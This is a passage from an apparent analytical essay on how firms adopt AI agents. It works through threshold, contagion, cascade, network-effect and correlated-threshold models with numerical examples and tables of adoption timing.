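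When Y is close to 1, X is simply F, and adoption follows the threshold distribution with no delay from contact. The slow spread of news used to provide some protection against abrupt change. Suppose a price cut makes AI agents worthwhile for all 1,000 firms overnight. If firms learn of it at the corn farmers' pace, with n = 1, adoption still takes 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90%. With n = 52, most of the change happens within a month, and any smoothing has to come from something other than slow news.

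Simple delay could provide some of the smoothing. Young analyses people who know about an innovation but put off adopting it, for instance until their current equipment wears out. If firms reconsider their software once a year on average, at random dates, adoption takes 2.2 years to rise from 10% to 90%, even though every firm knows about the new product and would benefit from it. Adoption is fastest at the beginning. Young proves that this remains true however much people differ in how long they delay, so this kind of delay cannot produce an S-curve by itself.

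Some information about AI also spreads more slowly than the news that it exists. The airline with the refund agent can read about a new model within hours, but it needs longer to learn how often the agent would get its own passengers' refunds wrong, or how to reorganise its staff around the agent. Other people's choices can matter even to buyers who know a product well. In *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion*, van den Bulte and Stremersch (2003) found that products with competing technical standards had a higher ratio of q to p, which they interpreted as a sign of social influence. One plausible reason is that buyers who have long known about a product still want to see which standard others choose.

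## Firms that wait to see what other firms do

An airline that knows all about a new AI agent may still wait until several other airlines have used it. Its threshold is then the share of other firms that must adopt first. Each firm that adopts can push another past its threshold, so adoption can spread even if the technology doesn't improve further. Adoption can also stop early, even if most firms would adopt once enough others had.

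### Two crowds that differ by one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

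If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, one person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them. He meant the model to cover innovations too. By the same reasoning, an industry in which few firms use AI may contain almost the same mix of firms as one in which nearly all do.

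If everyone reconsiders once per round, the share that has joined after the next round is the share whose thresholds the present level has reached:

A(t + 1) = F(A(t))

This is the adoption identity with adoption itself as the driver. Granovetter solved it with a diagram that plots F(A) against A and adds a 45-degree line, along which F(A) = A. Where the curve is above the line, more people are willing to join than have joined, so adoption rises. Where the curve meets the line, everyone willing to join has already joined. Adoption that starts from zero therefore stops at the first crossing, even if the curve rises above the line again at higher levels of adoption. In the altered crowd, the curve first meets the line at 1%, or one rioter. If a second person had joined for any reason, everyone else would have followed.

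Granovetter got the same kind of result without a missing person when he gave the crowd normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25%. As he raised the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2 percentage points. The table shows the calculations from his equation on either side of that point.

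| Round | Adoption, standard deviation 12 points | Adoption, standard deviation 13 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| 9 | 3.9% | 23% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 45% |
| 11 | 4.0% | 94% |
| 12 | 4.0% | 100% |

If a round is a quarter of a year, the second group takes 18 months to approach 10% adoption, then goes from 23% to 94% in six months, although nothing outside the group has changed. This jump is hard to predict from early adoption because the number of new adopters falls in each of the first four rounds. A smooth improvement in the technology can also cause a sudden jump. In the first group, a price cut that lowered every threshold by one point would raise final adoption from 4% to nearly 100%.

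More variety among firms produced the surge here, because it supplied the few early adopters that the others were waiting for. But a great deal of variety prevents a surge. When the standard deviation of thresholds is 40 points or more, the cumulative normal curve is never steeper than the 45-degree line, so it crosses the line only once and a small change in thresholds can no longer make adoption jump.

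Physicists find a similar pattern in a bundle of fibres under a growing load, where each fibre that breaks shifts its share of the load to the rest. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, point out that this model has the same structure as Granovetter's. If the fibres are alike, the first few breaks can cause the whole bundle to break, while a bundle with widely varying strengths breaks gradually. The load corresponds to an outside driver of adoption, such as a falling price. Identical firms that were all waiting for a quarter of their industry to adopt AI would never start by themselves, but once a falling price persuaded them to adopt it without waiting, they would all switch together.

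Chance also strongly affects small groups. Granovetter supposed that crowds of 100 form at random from a city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. In 37% of the crowds nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody riots. In another 14% one person does, but nobody has a threshold of 1%, so only that person riots. About half of all crowds therefore end with one rioter or none, though the city as a whole could have a riot that everyone joins. Industries of a few dozen firms that mainly watch each other could differ just as much, and their separate surges in adoption would partly average out in national figures.

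### How each kind of waiting shapes the curve

Besides contagion, Young considered social thresholds, where firms wait until enough others have adopted, and social learning, where they wait until others' results convince them. His method uses the acceleration of the adoption curve to tell these mechanisms apart, and it does not require knowing how much adopters differ.

For contagion, he started from the Bass model and let p and q differ between firms. Growth in adoption then satisfies

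(dA/dt) / [A(1 − A)] = q̄ + p̄/A

where q̄ and p̄ are the averages among firms that have not yet adopted. The firms that respond most readily tend to adopt first, which leaves less responsive firms behind. Young proved that the right-hand side always falls over time, however the coefficients vary. Growth equals this falling quantity multiplied by A(1 − A), which is largest at one half. So contagion cannot speed up once half of the eventual adopters have adopted, and a curve that is still accelerating at 60% must have another cause.

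Social thresholds allow much more violent curves. Young assumed that firms whose thresholds adoption has reached do not all act at once but at a rate λ:

dA/dt = λ[F(A) − A]

Differentiating this gives

(d²A/dt²) / (dA/dt) = λ[f(A) − 1]

Adoption speeds up when the density of thresholds, f, is above 1 and slows down when f is below 1. In exponential growth, the speed of adoption rises at a constant percentage rate. If adoption begins in the lower tail of a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds, each new adopter at first brings in more followers than the last, so f rises and the percentage rate rises with it. Adoption that speeds up from the start therefore initially grows faster than exponentially.

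Young illustrated this with two normal distributions of thresholds. In the first, the average is 50% and the standard deviation is 50 points. Adoption slows from the beginning and levels off at 50%, where the curve of F crosses the 45-degree line. In the second, the average is 10% and the standard deviation is 10 points. Adoption accelerates faster than exponentially up to 10% and continues until nearly every firm has adopted. In both populations, 16% of firms would adopt with no encouragement. Young set λ to 4. If the unit of time is a year, a willing firm takes three months to act on average, and the second population goes from 10% to 90% adoption in about seven months. The first takes about two and a half years to go from 10% to 90% of its 50% ceiling.

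A firm that learns from results needs to see how others fared, and a count of adopters tells it little about that. Suppose an AI agent really saves $6 for every invoice it handles. A sceptical firm expects it to save only $2 and holds this opinion as firmly as if it had seen ten results. If running the agent costs the firm $4 an invoice, it will change its mind after n results from other firms, where

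n = 10 × (4 − 2) / (6 − 4) = 10

A firm with the same opinion but a cost of $5.50 needs 10 × (5.50 − 2) / (6 − 5.50) = 70 results. One whose cost is above $6 will never adopt, and is right not to. These figures ignore luck in the results a firm hears about. Firms with little to gain need far more evidence than firms with a lot to gain, so learning from results spreads out the dates when they switch.

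In Young's model, what counts is the total of all results so far, which grows with the number of adopters and with the time they have been using the product:

dA/dt = λ[F(∫A ds) − A]

When a technology launches, firms have no results to learn from. The first to adopt are optimists who need no evidence. They adopt at a falling rate as fewer of them remain, and because they are few, evidence builds up slowly. Adoption driven by learning therefore always slows at first, whatever the distribution of thresholds. It may speed up later, and if it does so while the density of thresholds is rising, growth again becomes faster than exponential.

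Young's published article uses Ryan and Gross's survey of Iowa corn farmers to illustrate this approach. Corn is an awkward case for the learning model, because Griliches found very strong acceleration in the early years of adoption. In the working version, Young argues that the model is consistent with this acceleration if results arrive in bunches. Farmers tried the new seed once each growing season and all saw the outcome at harvest. This is plausible, but it means dropping the model's clearest prediction for any technology that buyers evaluate on a fixed calendar. Companies that run AI trials within yearly budgets might be in the same position.

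More importantly for AI, Young notes that adopters may give old results less weight, and that if they discount them quickly, learning behaves much like the social-threshold model. Firms have good reason to discount results from one AI model, because those results are only a weak guide to the model that replaces it a few months later. Learning about AI could then accelerate from the start.

These tests also do not rule out an outside cause, because a falling price can produce an adoption curve of almost any shape. Faster-than-exponential growth in AI use would be evidence against simple contagion, but either firms watching each other or rapid progress in the technology could cause it.

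### Copying choices without seeing results

Firms often learn that a rival has bought an AI product long before they learn whether it paid off. In 1992 Banerjee and, independently, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how sensible people in this position can end up ignoring their own information, which the second group called an *information cascade*.

Suppose an AI product is equally likely to be worth buying or not. Each firm runs a trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The firms then decide one after another, and each can see what earlier firms chose but not their trial results. A firm whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own trial.

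If the first two firms buy, the third can work out that both had good trials. It then buys even if its own trial went badly, because it has two good results against one bad. The fourth firm knows that the third would have bought in any case, so it learns nothing from that purchase and also buys whatever its own trial showed. The same is true of every later firm, so from the third firm on, purchases give no information about the buyers' trials.

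The first two firms agree 58% of the time, which starts a cascade. If they disagree, the next two firms are in the same position as the first two. When the product is worth buying, the chance that all later firms end up refusing it is 0.09/0.58, or about one in six. If 1,000 firms pooled their trials instead, they would almost certainly reach the right answer.

Adoption in a cascade is sudden because firms act alike even when their evidence differs. Firms whose own trials went badly would otherwise have waited, but in a cascade they buy as soon as their turn comes. How long adoption takes then depends only on how fast firms make decisions.

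A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on two good trials however many firms have bought. If someone publishes one bad trial, no more reliable than the others, the next firm whose own trial went badly has two good results and two bad ones. It then follows its own result and doesn't buy. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of three decades of research on such models, lists wrong decisions, fragile mass behaviour and a complete halt to learning among the possible consequences.

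The argument is weaker if firms know that they differ. An airline learns little from a software company's purchase about whether the same agent would handle refunds well, so it has more reason to trust its own trial. Buyers also eventually see their own results, and a firm that pays for AI by the month can cancel if the product disappoints. A wave of adoption that began as copying might therefore reverse quickly, which would be unlikely with investment in steel mills.

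### Evidence that people learn from other adopters

Firms in the same place may adopt together without influencing each other. A price cut, a new model or a persuasive salesman can reach all of them in the same month, and firms that do business together already tend to be alike. Clustered adoption is therefore weak evidence that firms learn from each other.

Some of the best evidence comes from farming. Foster and Rosenzweig (1995), whom Young cites, used repeated surveys of Indian households during the Green Revolution, when high-yielding seeds spread through the country. Poor knowledge of how to manage the new seeds held farmers back, and a farmer's profits from them rose with his own experience and his neighbours'. Studying profits helps to separate learning from imitation, since merely copying his neighbours' choice of seed would not make a farmer better at growing it. The pattern could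 still partly reflect a common cause, such as an adviser who taught the whole village.

Conley and Udry (2010) studied Ghanaian farmers who had begun to grow pineapples. They asked each farmer who he or she discussed farming with, so they could distinguish a farmer's sources of information from people who merely farmed nearby. After allowing for growing conditions that neighbours shared, they found that farmers moved their fertiliser use towards that of contacts who had done surprisingly well. They found no such effect for maize, a crop that the farmers already knew how to grow. Shared weather or prices would probably have produced the effect in both crops.

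Learning from neighbours also depends on how similar the neighbours are. Munshi (2004) found that wheat growers in the Indian Green Revolution responded strongly to their neighbours' experience, while rice growers, whose results depended more on the particular farm, experimented more themselves. Large organisations adopting AI agents are probably more like the rice growers, because their results depend so much on their own records and procedures.

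But slow adoption does not always mean slow learning. According to *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (2009), the farmers with the highest estimated gross returns to hybrid maize did not plant it, but poor infrastructure made the seed expensive for them to get. They look like a modern case of David's "rational non-adopters".

### Measuring how many others people wait for

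Real-world adoption data rarely show a buyer's threshold, because each buyer decides only at the level of adoption at the time. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) got around this by asking 399 people to decide in advance whether they would adopt each of seven products if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers did. Each product was an urn of 40 balls. Participants who adopted it drew one ball and won 300 points if it was blue and nothing if it was orange, while those who refused received a certain 100 points. The points were worth money.

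About 93% of the answers fitted a threshold, meaning that participants who adopted when a given number of peers had done so also adopted when more had. When participants could see all the balls and 90% were blue, the average threshold among those willing to adopt at all was 0.30 peers out of four. When half of the balls were hidden, the average rose to 1.59, and the share of people whose decision depended on their peers rose from 14% to 58%.

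Participants also waited when they had nothing to learn about the odds. When they could see all the balls and half were blue, adopting earned an average of 150 points and refusing earned 100, yet adopters wanted an average of 1.83 peers to go first. They may have wanted reassurance that the gamble was sensible, or they may have preferred company. Managers who must justify a purchase to a board could have similar motives, but the results may not carry over to firms because the experiment tested individuals with small sums at stake.

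Between the two urns with no hidden balls, the average threshold fell from 46% of peers for the worse product to 8% for the better one. An improvement in AI could therefore make many firms less dependent on the example of others at the same time, in addition to carrying AI's capability past fixed thresholds. The normal distributions above suggest that even a small shift of this kind can turn stalled adoption into rapid adoption. Thresholds still varied widely for every product, which tends to make adoption more gradual. When Lazzaro and colleagues simulated the spread of each product through a network with the measured thresholds, the less attractive products hardly spread beyond the two people who started with them.

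### Whether firms copy each other's use of AI

Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (2026), in *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, simulated 1,000 firms, each of which could see about four others. They compared three adoption rules, starting with 1% of firms using digital technology. When firms adopted at random at a fixed rate, the median simulation reached 50% adoption, but going from 10% to 50% took 83 periods. When firms adopted once enough of their neighbours had, the median simulation ended at 1.2% adoption. When firms looked only at neighbours that were doing better than themselves, adoption took off rapidly in at least 99% of simulations.

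This contrast depends heavily on the assumptions. The value of digital firms grew by an average of 150% per period, compared with 15% for conventional firms. After five periods at those rates, a digital firm is worth nearly 50 times as much as a conventional firm that started at the same value, so most of the neighbours ahead of a conventional firm are soon digital. Almirall and colleagues say the simulation is meant to explain a mechanism, not to make a forecast, and they chose settings close to the tipping point for adoption so that differences between the rules would be easy to see.

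AI adopters have no visible lead over other firms at present. Few executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported any effect on employment or productivity, so a firm looking for successful users to imitate would have trouble finding them. If firms decide by copying successful users, this slows adoption now. It could also lead to a burst of adoption later, if AI put a few firms clearly ahead and their competitors noticed at about the same time.

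Research on how organisations decide about AI indicates that peers play a role but does not measure how large it is. Interviewees in *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) mentioned learning collectively through contact with peers, fear of missing out, and peer pressure against automation. That pressure would raise thresholds rather than lower them. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) describes another channel, in which skilled workers take their AI know-how with them when they change jobs. A firm that hires them may adopt AI soon after their former employer did, which would look like copying in the data even if its managers had never paid attention to the other firm.

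An experiment could separate these explanations better than surveys can. Researchers could offer a free AI agent to randomly chosen firms, then compare adoption among those firms' suppliers and competitors with adoption among the suppliers and competitors of firms that received no offer. A new model release or a price cut would affect both groups equally, so any difference in adoption would come from the free agents. The researchers could also share the trial results with only some of the competitors, to find out whether firms respond to the results or just to the fact that others have adopted. Even then, competitors might respond because a rival's AI use takes away their customers, which changes the value of adoption as well as what they know about it.

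## When adoption pays more, or less, as others adopt

Other firms' choices can change what a firm earns from a technology as well as what it knows about it. An AI agent that finds hotel rooms for stranded passengers is worth more to an airline if the hotels have agents that can answer it. An agent that lets the airline undercut its rivals is worth less once the rivals have one too. Economists speak of *complementarity* when one adopter's gain rises as others adopt, and call firms' choices *strategic substitutes* when it falls. (Tasks within one firm can also be complements, but that affects output more than adoption.)

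### Firms that would all gain and still wait

Suppose an airline and a hotel chain exchange bookings by phone and email, and each is considering a system in which their AI agents deal with each other. If both switch, each firm's result will fall between a loss of $4 million a year and a gain of $6 million a year, with every amount in that range equally likely. Each firm knows its own figure but not the other's. A firm that switches alone ends up $8 million worse off than if the other had also switched, and a firm that keeps the old system neither gains nor loses. Each can switch this year or next, and neither can switch back.

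A firm with a positive gain will switch if the other already has. But there is a 40% chance that the other firm's gain is negative and it won't follow, so moving first costs an expected 0.4 × $8 million = $3.2 million. A firm with a gain of $4 million therefore makes an average of $0.8 million by moving first. It makes the same average by waiting, because there is a 20% chance that the other firm has a gain above $4 million and moves first. Any firm with a smaller gain does better to wait.

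Both firms' gains are positive 36% of the time. In 16% of all cases, both gains are between zero and $4 million, and neither firm switches. So the firms keep the old system in 44% of the cases in which both would prefer the new one.

This simplifies a model by Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, who call such delay *excess inertia*. They found that it cannot occur if firms have identical preferences and know everything about each other. Suppose ten such firms decide one after another. If nine have switched, the tenth will too. The ninth knows this, so it switches once eight have, and the same reasoning works back to the first firm. In this model, firms wait because they are uncertain about each other.

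Talking can therefore help, because the airline and the hotel chain would both switch if they could honestly tell each other that they would gain. Talk is less useful when one firm would gain a lot and the other would lose a little, because the reluctant firm can announce that it won't switch.

A large group of existing users can either slow or speed up the adoption of a new technology. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that when users must change over gradually, the early ones suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, which produces *excess inertia*. But a new standard also strands the people who stay with the old one, which can produce *excess momentum*. For example, if most airlines closed their call centres because most customers had AI agents, the other customers might have to get agents even if they disliked them.

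Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, studied customers who care how many others will use a product. Compatibility between products lets a small seller's customers reach the large seller's network, so small sellers tend to want it, and a large seller may refuse it even when customers would benefit.

Chance can also decide which product wins, as the economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989. Suppose half of all buyers prefer product A by $10,000, the other half prefer B by the same amount, and each existing customer makes a product worth $1,000 more to new buyers. Buyers arrive in random order. Once one product leads by more than ten customers, which takes 121 purchases on average, every later buyer chooses it. This *lock-in* affects which AI product firms choose and need not slow AI adoption overall, though some buyers may wait until a winner emerges.

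### The condition for tipping

The adoption identity can include the effect of other adopters. Let J be the extra value a firm gets when everyone else adopts instead of no one, measured in the same units as the driver. If J is 2, universal adoption is worth as much to a firm as a rise of 2 in the driver. A firm then adopts if x + J·A is at least its threshold, so

A = F(x + J·A)

Granovetter's crowd is the special case in which only the number of others matters. Differentiating with respect to x gives

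dA/dx = f / (1 − J·f)

where f is the density of thresholds at x + J·A. The denominator measures feedback. For normally distributed thresholds with a standard deviation σ of 1, the density in the middle is 0.4. If J = 2, every 100 firms that a price cut brings in attract about 80 more, those 80 attract 64 more, and so on, for a total of nearly 500. Adoption is therefore about five times steeper at its middle than it would be without feedback.

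If J·f reaches 1, each group of new adopters brings in another group at least as large, and adoption jumps. The curve stays continuous as long as J times the peak density is below 1. The peak density of a normal distribution is 0.399/σ, so the condition is

J < 2.5σ

The table shows the effect for σ = 1, assuming that the driver rises by one unit a year, every firm eventually adopts, and firms respond immediately to the current level of adoption.

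| J | Steepness at the middle compared with J = 0 | 10–90 time | Jump in adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 31 months | None |
| 1 | 1.7 times | 21 months | None |
| 2 | 5 times | 12 months | None |
| 2.6 | Vertical | 6 months | From 39% to 71% |
| 3 | Vertical | 2 months | From 27% to 90% |

Firms need time to sign contracts and change their procedures, so a jump in the equation would in practice be a fast rise. Even moderate feedback (J = 2) cuts the 10–90 time by more than half without causing a jump.

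With J = 3, adoption also depends on history. When the driver is 1.5 below the average threshold, adoption can settle at either 14% or 86%. An industry that starts with few users stays at 14% until the driver rises a little further, while one that starts with many stays at 86%. Physicists call this *hysteresis*. Krueger and colleagues explain that the term comes from iron magnets, which flip direction at different field strengths depending on whether the field is rising or falling.

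When firms differ as much as they do here, adoption jumps only if the feedback is strong. Suppose the driver is the cost of AI, measured in logarithms. With σ = 1, adoption jumps only if having everyone else adopt is worth more to a firm than a 92% price cut. With σ = 0.5, it must be worth more than a 71% cut.

The standard deviation can be misleading when some firms are very similar. Suppose 80% of firms have thresholds with σ = 2, and the other 20% have the same average threshold but σ = 0.2, perhaps because they all run the same accounting software. The overall standard deviation is 1.8, so the limit for J would be about 4.5 if the distribution were normal. But the limit calculated from the actual peak density is 1.8. With J = 2, adoption jumps from 44% to 61%.

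### How differences between firms prevent tipping

The condition J < 2.5σ compares the strength of feedback with the differences between firms. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, derived a similar condition for people who want to conform. They used the logistic distribution instead of the normal and found that several levels of adoption can sustain themselves once social influence exceeds a certain strength. For logistic thresholds the limit is J = 2.2σ, so the exact shape of the bell curve makes little difference.

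Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann (2000), in *Ruling Out Multiplicity and Indeterminacy*, asked how much people must differ for only one outcome to be possible. In their model, people choose for life between farming and manufacturing, and each manufacturing worker produces more when more people work in manufacturing. If people are similarly productive, the economy can settle at several levels of manufacturing, and expectations can be self-fulfilling. If they differ enough, there is only one outcome. Some people are then so good at manufacturing that they choose it whatever others do, and some are so bad at it that they never choose it.

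The local condition in Herrendorf and colleagues' proof has the same form as the one above, with the density of people who are close to indifferent multiplied by the strength of the gain from others' choices. But their workers look ahead. When people care more about the future, or when more of them are making the decision at any time, they must differ more to rule out self-fulfilling expectations. A shared belief that everyone is about to switch may therefore come true more easily if firms reconsider their AI contracts every few months.

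Differences between firms cannot always prevent a trap. Herrendorf and colleagues' result requires that some people choose manufacturing even if nobody else does. If an AI agent can negotiate only with other agents, it is useless to the first buyer, so zero adoption can persist however much firms differ.

Their result also depends on the choice being yes or no. *On Payoff Heterogeneity in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, a reply, concludes that differences in payoffs matter mainly for such choices. Greater variety among firms is therefore a better reason to expect a smooth rise in the share of firms using AI than to expect a smooth rise in how much work each firm gives to it.

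In *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, Michard and Bouchaud looked for signs of feedback in real curves, using a physicist's version of the equation above. They measured how sharply the speed of change peaked in different countries. Without feedback, a peak half as wide should be twice as high, because the total change is the same. Close to the tipping point, they calculated, it should be only about 1.6 times as high, because height varies with width to the power −2/3. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (2012) contrasts this with the power of −1 in the "moving equilibrium" model, David's term for adoption driven by thresholds alone.

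They tested this on falling birth rates in European countries between 1950 and 2000, the spread of mobile phones in Europe in the 1990s, and how applause ends at concerts. The estimated powers were about −0.7 for mobile phones, −0.6 to −0.7 for birth rates and −0.64 for applause. Some audiences stopped clapping all at once, as the model predicts when people influence each other strongly.

These results are consistent with feedback but do not prove it. When heights and widths vary in this way, narrow peaks contain a smaller share of the total change. That could also happen if, say, half of a country's people were responding to something sudden and the other half to something gradual. Researchers could compare AI adoption across countries in the same way, but only after the speed of adoption has peaked in most of them.

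### When rivals' adoption lowers the gain

With strategic substitutes, J is negative. Each new adopter makes AI slightly less attractive to the firms that have not adopted, so the driver has to move further before they adopt. This flattens the curve. If J = −2 and σ = 1, the 10–90 time in the table rises from 31 months to 50.

When adoption pays less as others adopt, even identical firms can adopt at different times, as Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1981. Suppose five identical firms can use an AI agent to win customers from competitors outside their group. The extra profit totals $120,000 a year, split equally among the firms that use the agent, so one user gets $120,000, two get $60,000 each and five get $24,000 each. If the agent costs $120,000 a year and the cost falls by about 26% a year, one firm can afford to use it immediately, but if all five did, each would lose $96,000 a year. The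 second firm adopts after 2.3 years, when the cost has fallen to $60,000, and the others follow after 3.7, 4.6 and 5.4 years.

Identical firms thus take more than five years to adopt, but they do not profit equally. During the first 2.3 years, the first adopter makes about $77,000 while the others make nothing. In Reinganum's model, firms commit to their adoption dates in advance, so no other firm can move its date forward to become first.

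Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole removed that commitment in 1985. If firms can watch each other and react, each wants to be first, so one adopts slightly before its break-even date, another tries to adopt before that, and the race continues until being first is no better than being second. Economists call this *pre-emption*. With only two firms in the example, and ignoring interest, the first adopts 1.9 years earlier, when the agent still costs $211,000 a year, and its early losses use up the $77,000. Pre-emption here spreads adoption out, increasing the gap between the two adoptions from 2.3 years to 4.2.

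But Fudenberg and Tirole also found that when there is little advantage in being first, firms may all hold back and then adopt together at a late date. The result would look like tipping, although no firm gained from another's adoption.

Karshenas and Stoneman (1993), in *Rank, Stock, Order, and Epidemic Effects*, tested several of these ideas together using data on 1,056 British engineering and metalworking plants, 267 of which had adopted computer-controlled machine tools by 1980. They estimated how four kinds of influence affected the chance that a plant without the technology would adopt it. *Rank effects* come from differences between plants, such as size. *Stock effects* are the fall in a technology's value as more firms use it, as in Reinganum's model. *Order effects* are the advantages of adopting before others, which drive pre-emption. *Epidemic effects* come from the spread of information.

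Karshenas and Stoneman found that larger plants and plants in growing industries adopted sooner, which supports rank effects. A plant's chance of adopting also rose with time, even after they allowed for prices and the other factors, and they interpreted this rise as information spreading. Plants became more likely to adopt as the number of users grew, whereas a stock effect would have made them less likely to.

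The results for order effects were mixed. If early adopters gain an advantage, plants should adopt sooner when they expect many others to adopt soon. Karshenas and Stoneman found this pattern for 85% of plants when they treated the whole sample as one industry. When they looked within nine narrower industries, the estimated effect was negative for 70% of plants, the opposite of the prediction.

This is weak evidence against competition over the gains. A machine loses value to a plant when the plant's own competitors use it too, but even the nine industries probably combine plants that sell to different customers. Network gains or learning from other users could also have outweighed a real stock effect. The five largest firms' share of industry output made no significant difference either.

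*Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects of Technology Adoption* (2009) says evidence for stock and order effects had been elusive, but reports some in the spread of bounce protection programmes, through which American banks cover customers' overdrafts for a fee.

### Which of these forces affect AI adoption

For many current uses of AI, J is probably small. The software company whose programmers review an agent's code saves nearly the same amount whether or not other software companies have an agent. The company does benefit indirectly if many others use AI, since more job applicants will know how to work with AI and more software will connect to it.

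Shared protocols increase these indirect gains. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to data and other software, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. A software company can now build one connection to its product that serves the users of several AI systems, so each additional user of any of those systems gives the company more reason to build it.

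*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways for products to become compatible: buyers converge by themselves, a standards body negotiates, everyone follows a leader, or converters connect incompatible products. The protocol's early history looks like following a leader. In December 2025, Anthropic handed it to a body under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects.

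Language models can also act as converters. An agent that reads ordinary emails and web pages can deal with a hotel that has no agent, so the airline doesn't have to wait for its partners to adopt agents. This lowers J and reduces excess inertia. The exceptions are uses in which both sides need an agent, such as negotiations that take place in seconds or automatic payments between firms. Adoption is most likely to stall and then tip in these uses, but firms may still be far from that stage, since few have fully built AI into their core operations.

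Sharing development costs between firms, as in Li and colleagues' model, is another source of positive feedback. But this feedback doesn't have to hold adoption back at first, even if buyers don't coordinate, because a single seller can charge its first customers a low price if it expects later ones to cover the cost.

Competitive pressure is harder to classify. Suppose two firms each earn $10 million. If one adopts AI, it earns $14 million and the other earns $7 million. If both adopt, each earns $9 million. The first to adopt gains $4 million and the second gains only $2 million, so their choices are substitutes. If the firm left behind would instead earn only $3 million, the second firm would gain $6 million by adopting, and their choices would be complements. Executives who say competition forced them to adopt AI could be in either situation. In both, the two firms end up earning less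 than they did without AI.

There is little sign so far that competition has eroded firms' gains from AI. Most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported no effect on productivity. If competition had passed AI's benefits on to customers as lower prices, firms should still be producing more per worker. Some executives may think of productivity as sales per employee, in which case falling prices could hide a real gain. But it is more likely that the gains are still small for most firms.

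None of this evidence measures J. Surveys of AI adoption record whether a firm uses AI, not how much more it would gain if its suppliers or rivals did. Researchers could estimate J by adding a 10% discount to the free-agent experiment described earlier and comparing how firms respond to price with how they respond to others' adoption. They could give the discount to scattered firms, too few to change their partners' behaviour much. If a rise of 10 points in partners' adoption increased a firm's chance of adopting as much as the discount did, J would be about 1, with the driver measured as the logarithm of cost. At σ = 1, a J of 1 would shorten the 10–90 time by about a third, but it would be well below the level that causes a jump.

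The answer would probably differ between uses of AI, and even between firms that use it in the same way. A firm's gain from adopting depends mostly on whether its own suppliers, customers and rivals adopt, so J could be high among airlines and hotels and close to zero among software companies. Adoption could then tip at different dates in different industries.

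## What correlated thresholds do to the curve

Firms can also switch at about the same time without affecting each other, if they are all waiting for the same thing. The airline may be holding off on refund agents because current agents sometimes make up rules, and a bank may be holding off on loan agents for the same reason. One advance would satisfy both, and if the problem proved hard to solve, both would wait longer.

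### A shared part and a private part

Suppose that each adopter's threshold is

threshold = m + σ(√ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·ε)

Here m is the average threshold a forecaster expects, and σ is the standard deviation of the forecaster's uncertainty about any one adopter's threshold. All adopters share the same Z, the *common factor*, while each has its own ε. Z and ε are independent standard normal variables. The correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the variance that adopters share, and the square roots keep the total standard deviation at σ whatever ρ is. For AI, ρ could be large because one general model serves many different tasks.

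Banks use this model for loans. *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002) assumes that a borrower defaults when its assets are worth less than its debt. Asset values depend partly on the borrower and partly on the economy, which takes the place of Z.

Z has only one value, though nobody knows it in advance. Given that value, the share of adopters when the driver is at x is

A = Φ( (x − m − σ√ρ·Z) / (σ√(1−ρ)) )

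where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Z appears only in the numerator, so it moves the whole wave of adoption earlier or later without changing its shape. Only the private part spreads the wave out. If the driver moves at speed g, the 10–90 time of 2.56σ/g shrinks to

T = 2.56σ√(1−ρ) / g

Correlation halves the time at ρ = 0.75 and cuts it to a fifth at ρ = 0.96. The table uses σ = 1 and a cost that falls by 26% a year (g = 0.3).

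| ρ | 10–90 time | Gain in the fastest year | Standard deviation of the date when adoption reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 years | 12 points | None |
| 0.5 | 6.0 years | 17 points | 2.4 years |
| 0.75 | 4.3 years | 24 points | 2.9 years |
| 0.96 | 1.7 years | 55 points | 3.3 years |

As ρ rises, the adoption wave gets steeper and its date gets harder to predict. Tipping also gets easier, because the limit on feedback, J < 2.5σ, depends only on the private part of the spread, which shrinks as ρ rises. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0, adoption jumps only if the gain from others' adoption is equivalent to a price cut of about 92%. At ρ = 0.96, a gain equivalent to a 39% cut is enough.

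### Expected and actual paths

A forecaster who does not know Z can average over its possible values. The average share of adopters at x is then the chance that any one adopter's threshold is at or below x. Each threshold, taken alone, has mean m and standard deviation σ whatever ρ is, so the expected path is

E[A] = Φ( (x − m) / σ )

for every ρ. In the example, the expected path always takes 8.5 years to go from 10% to 90% and never gains more than 12 points in a year. At ρ = 0.96, adoption will actually gain 55 points in one year, and the forecaster cannot say which year.

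Averaging different people's forecasts has the same effect. Suppose five experts each expect adoption to go from 0% to 100% within a single year, but each names a different year from 2028 to 2032. Their average rises by 20 points a year for five years, a path that none of them expects.

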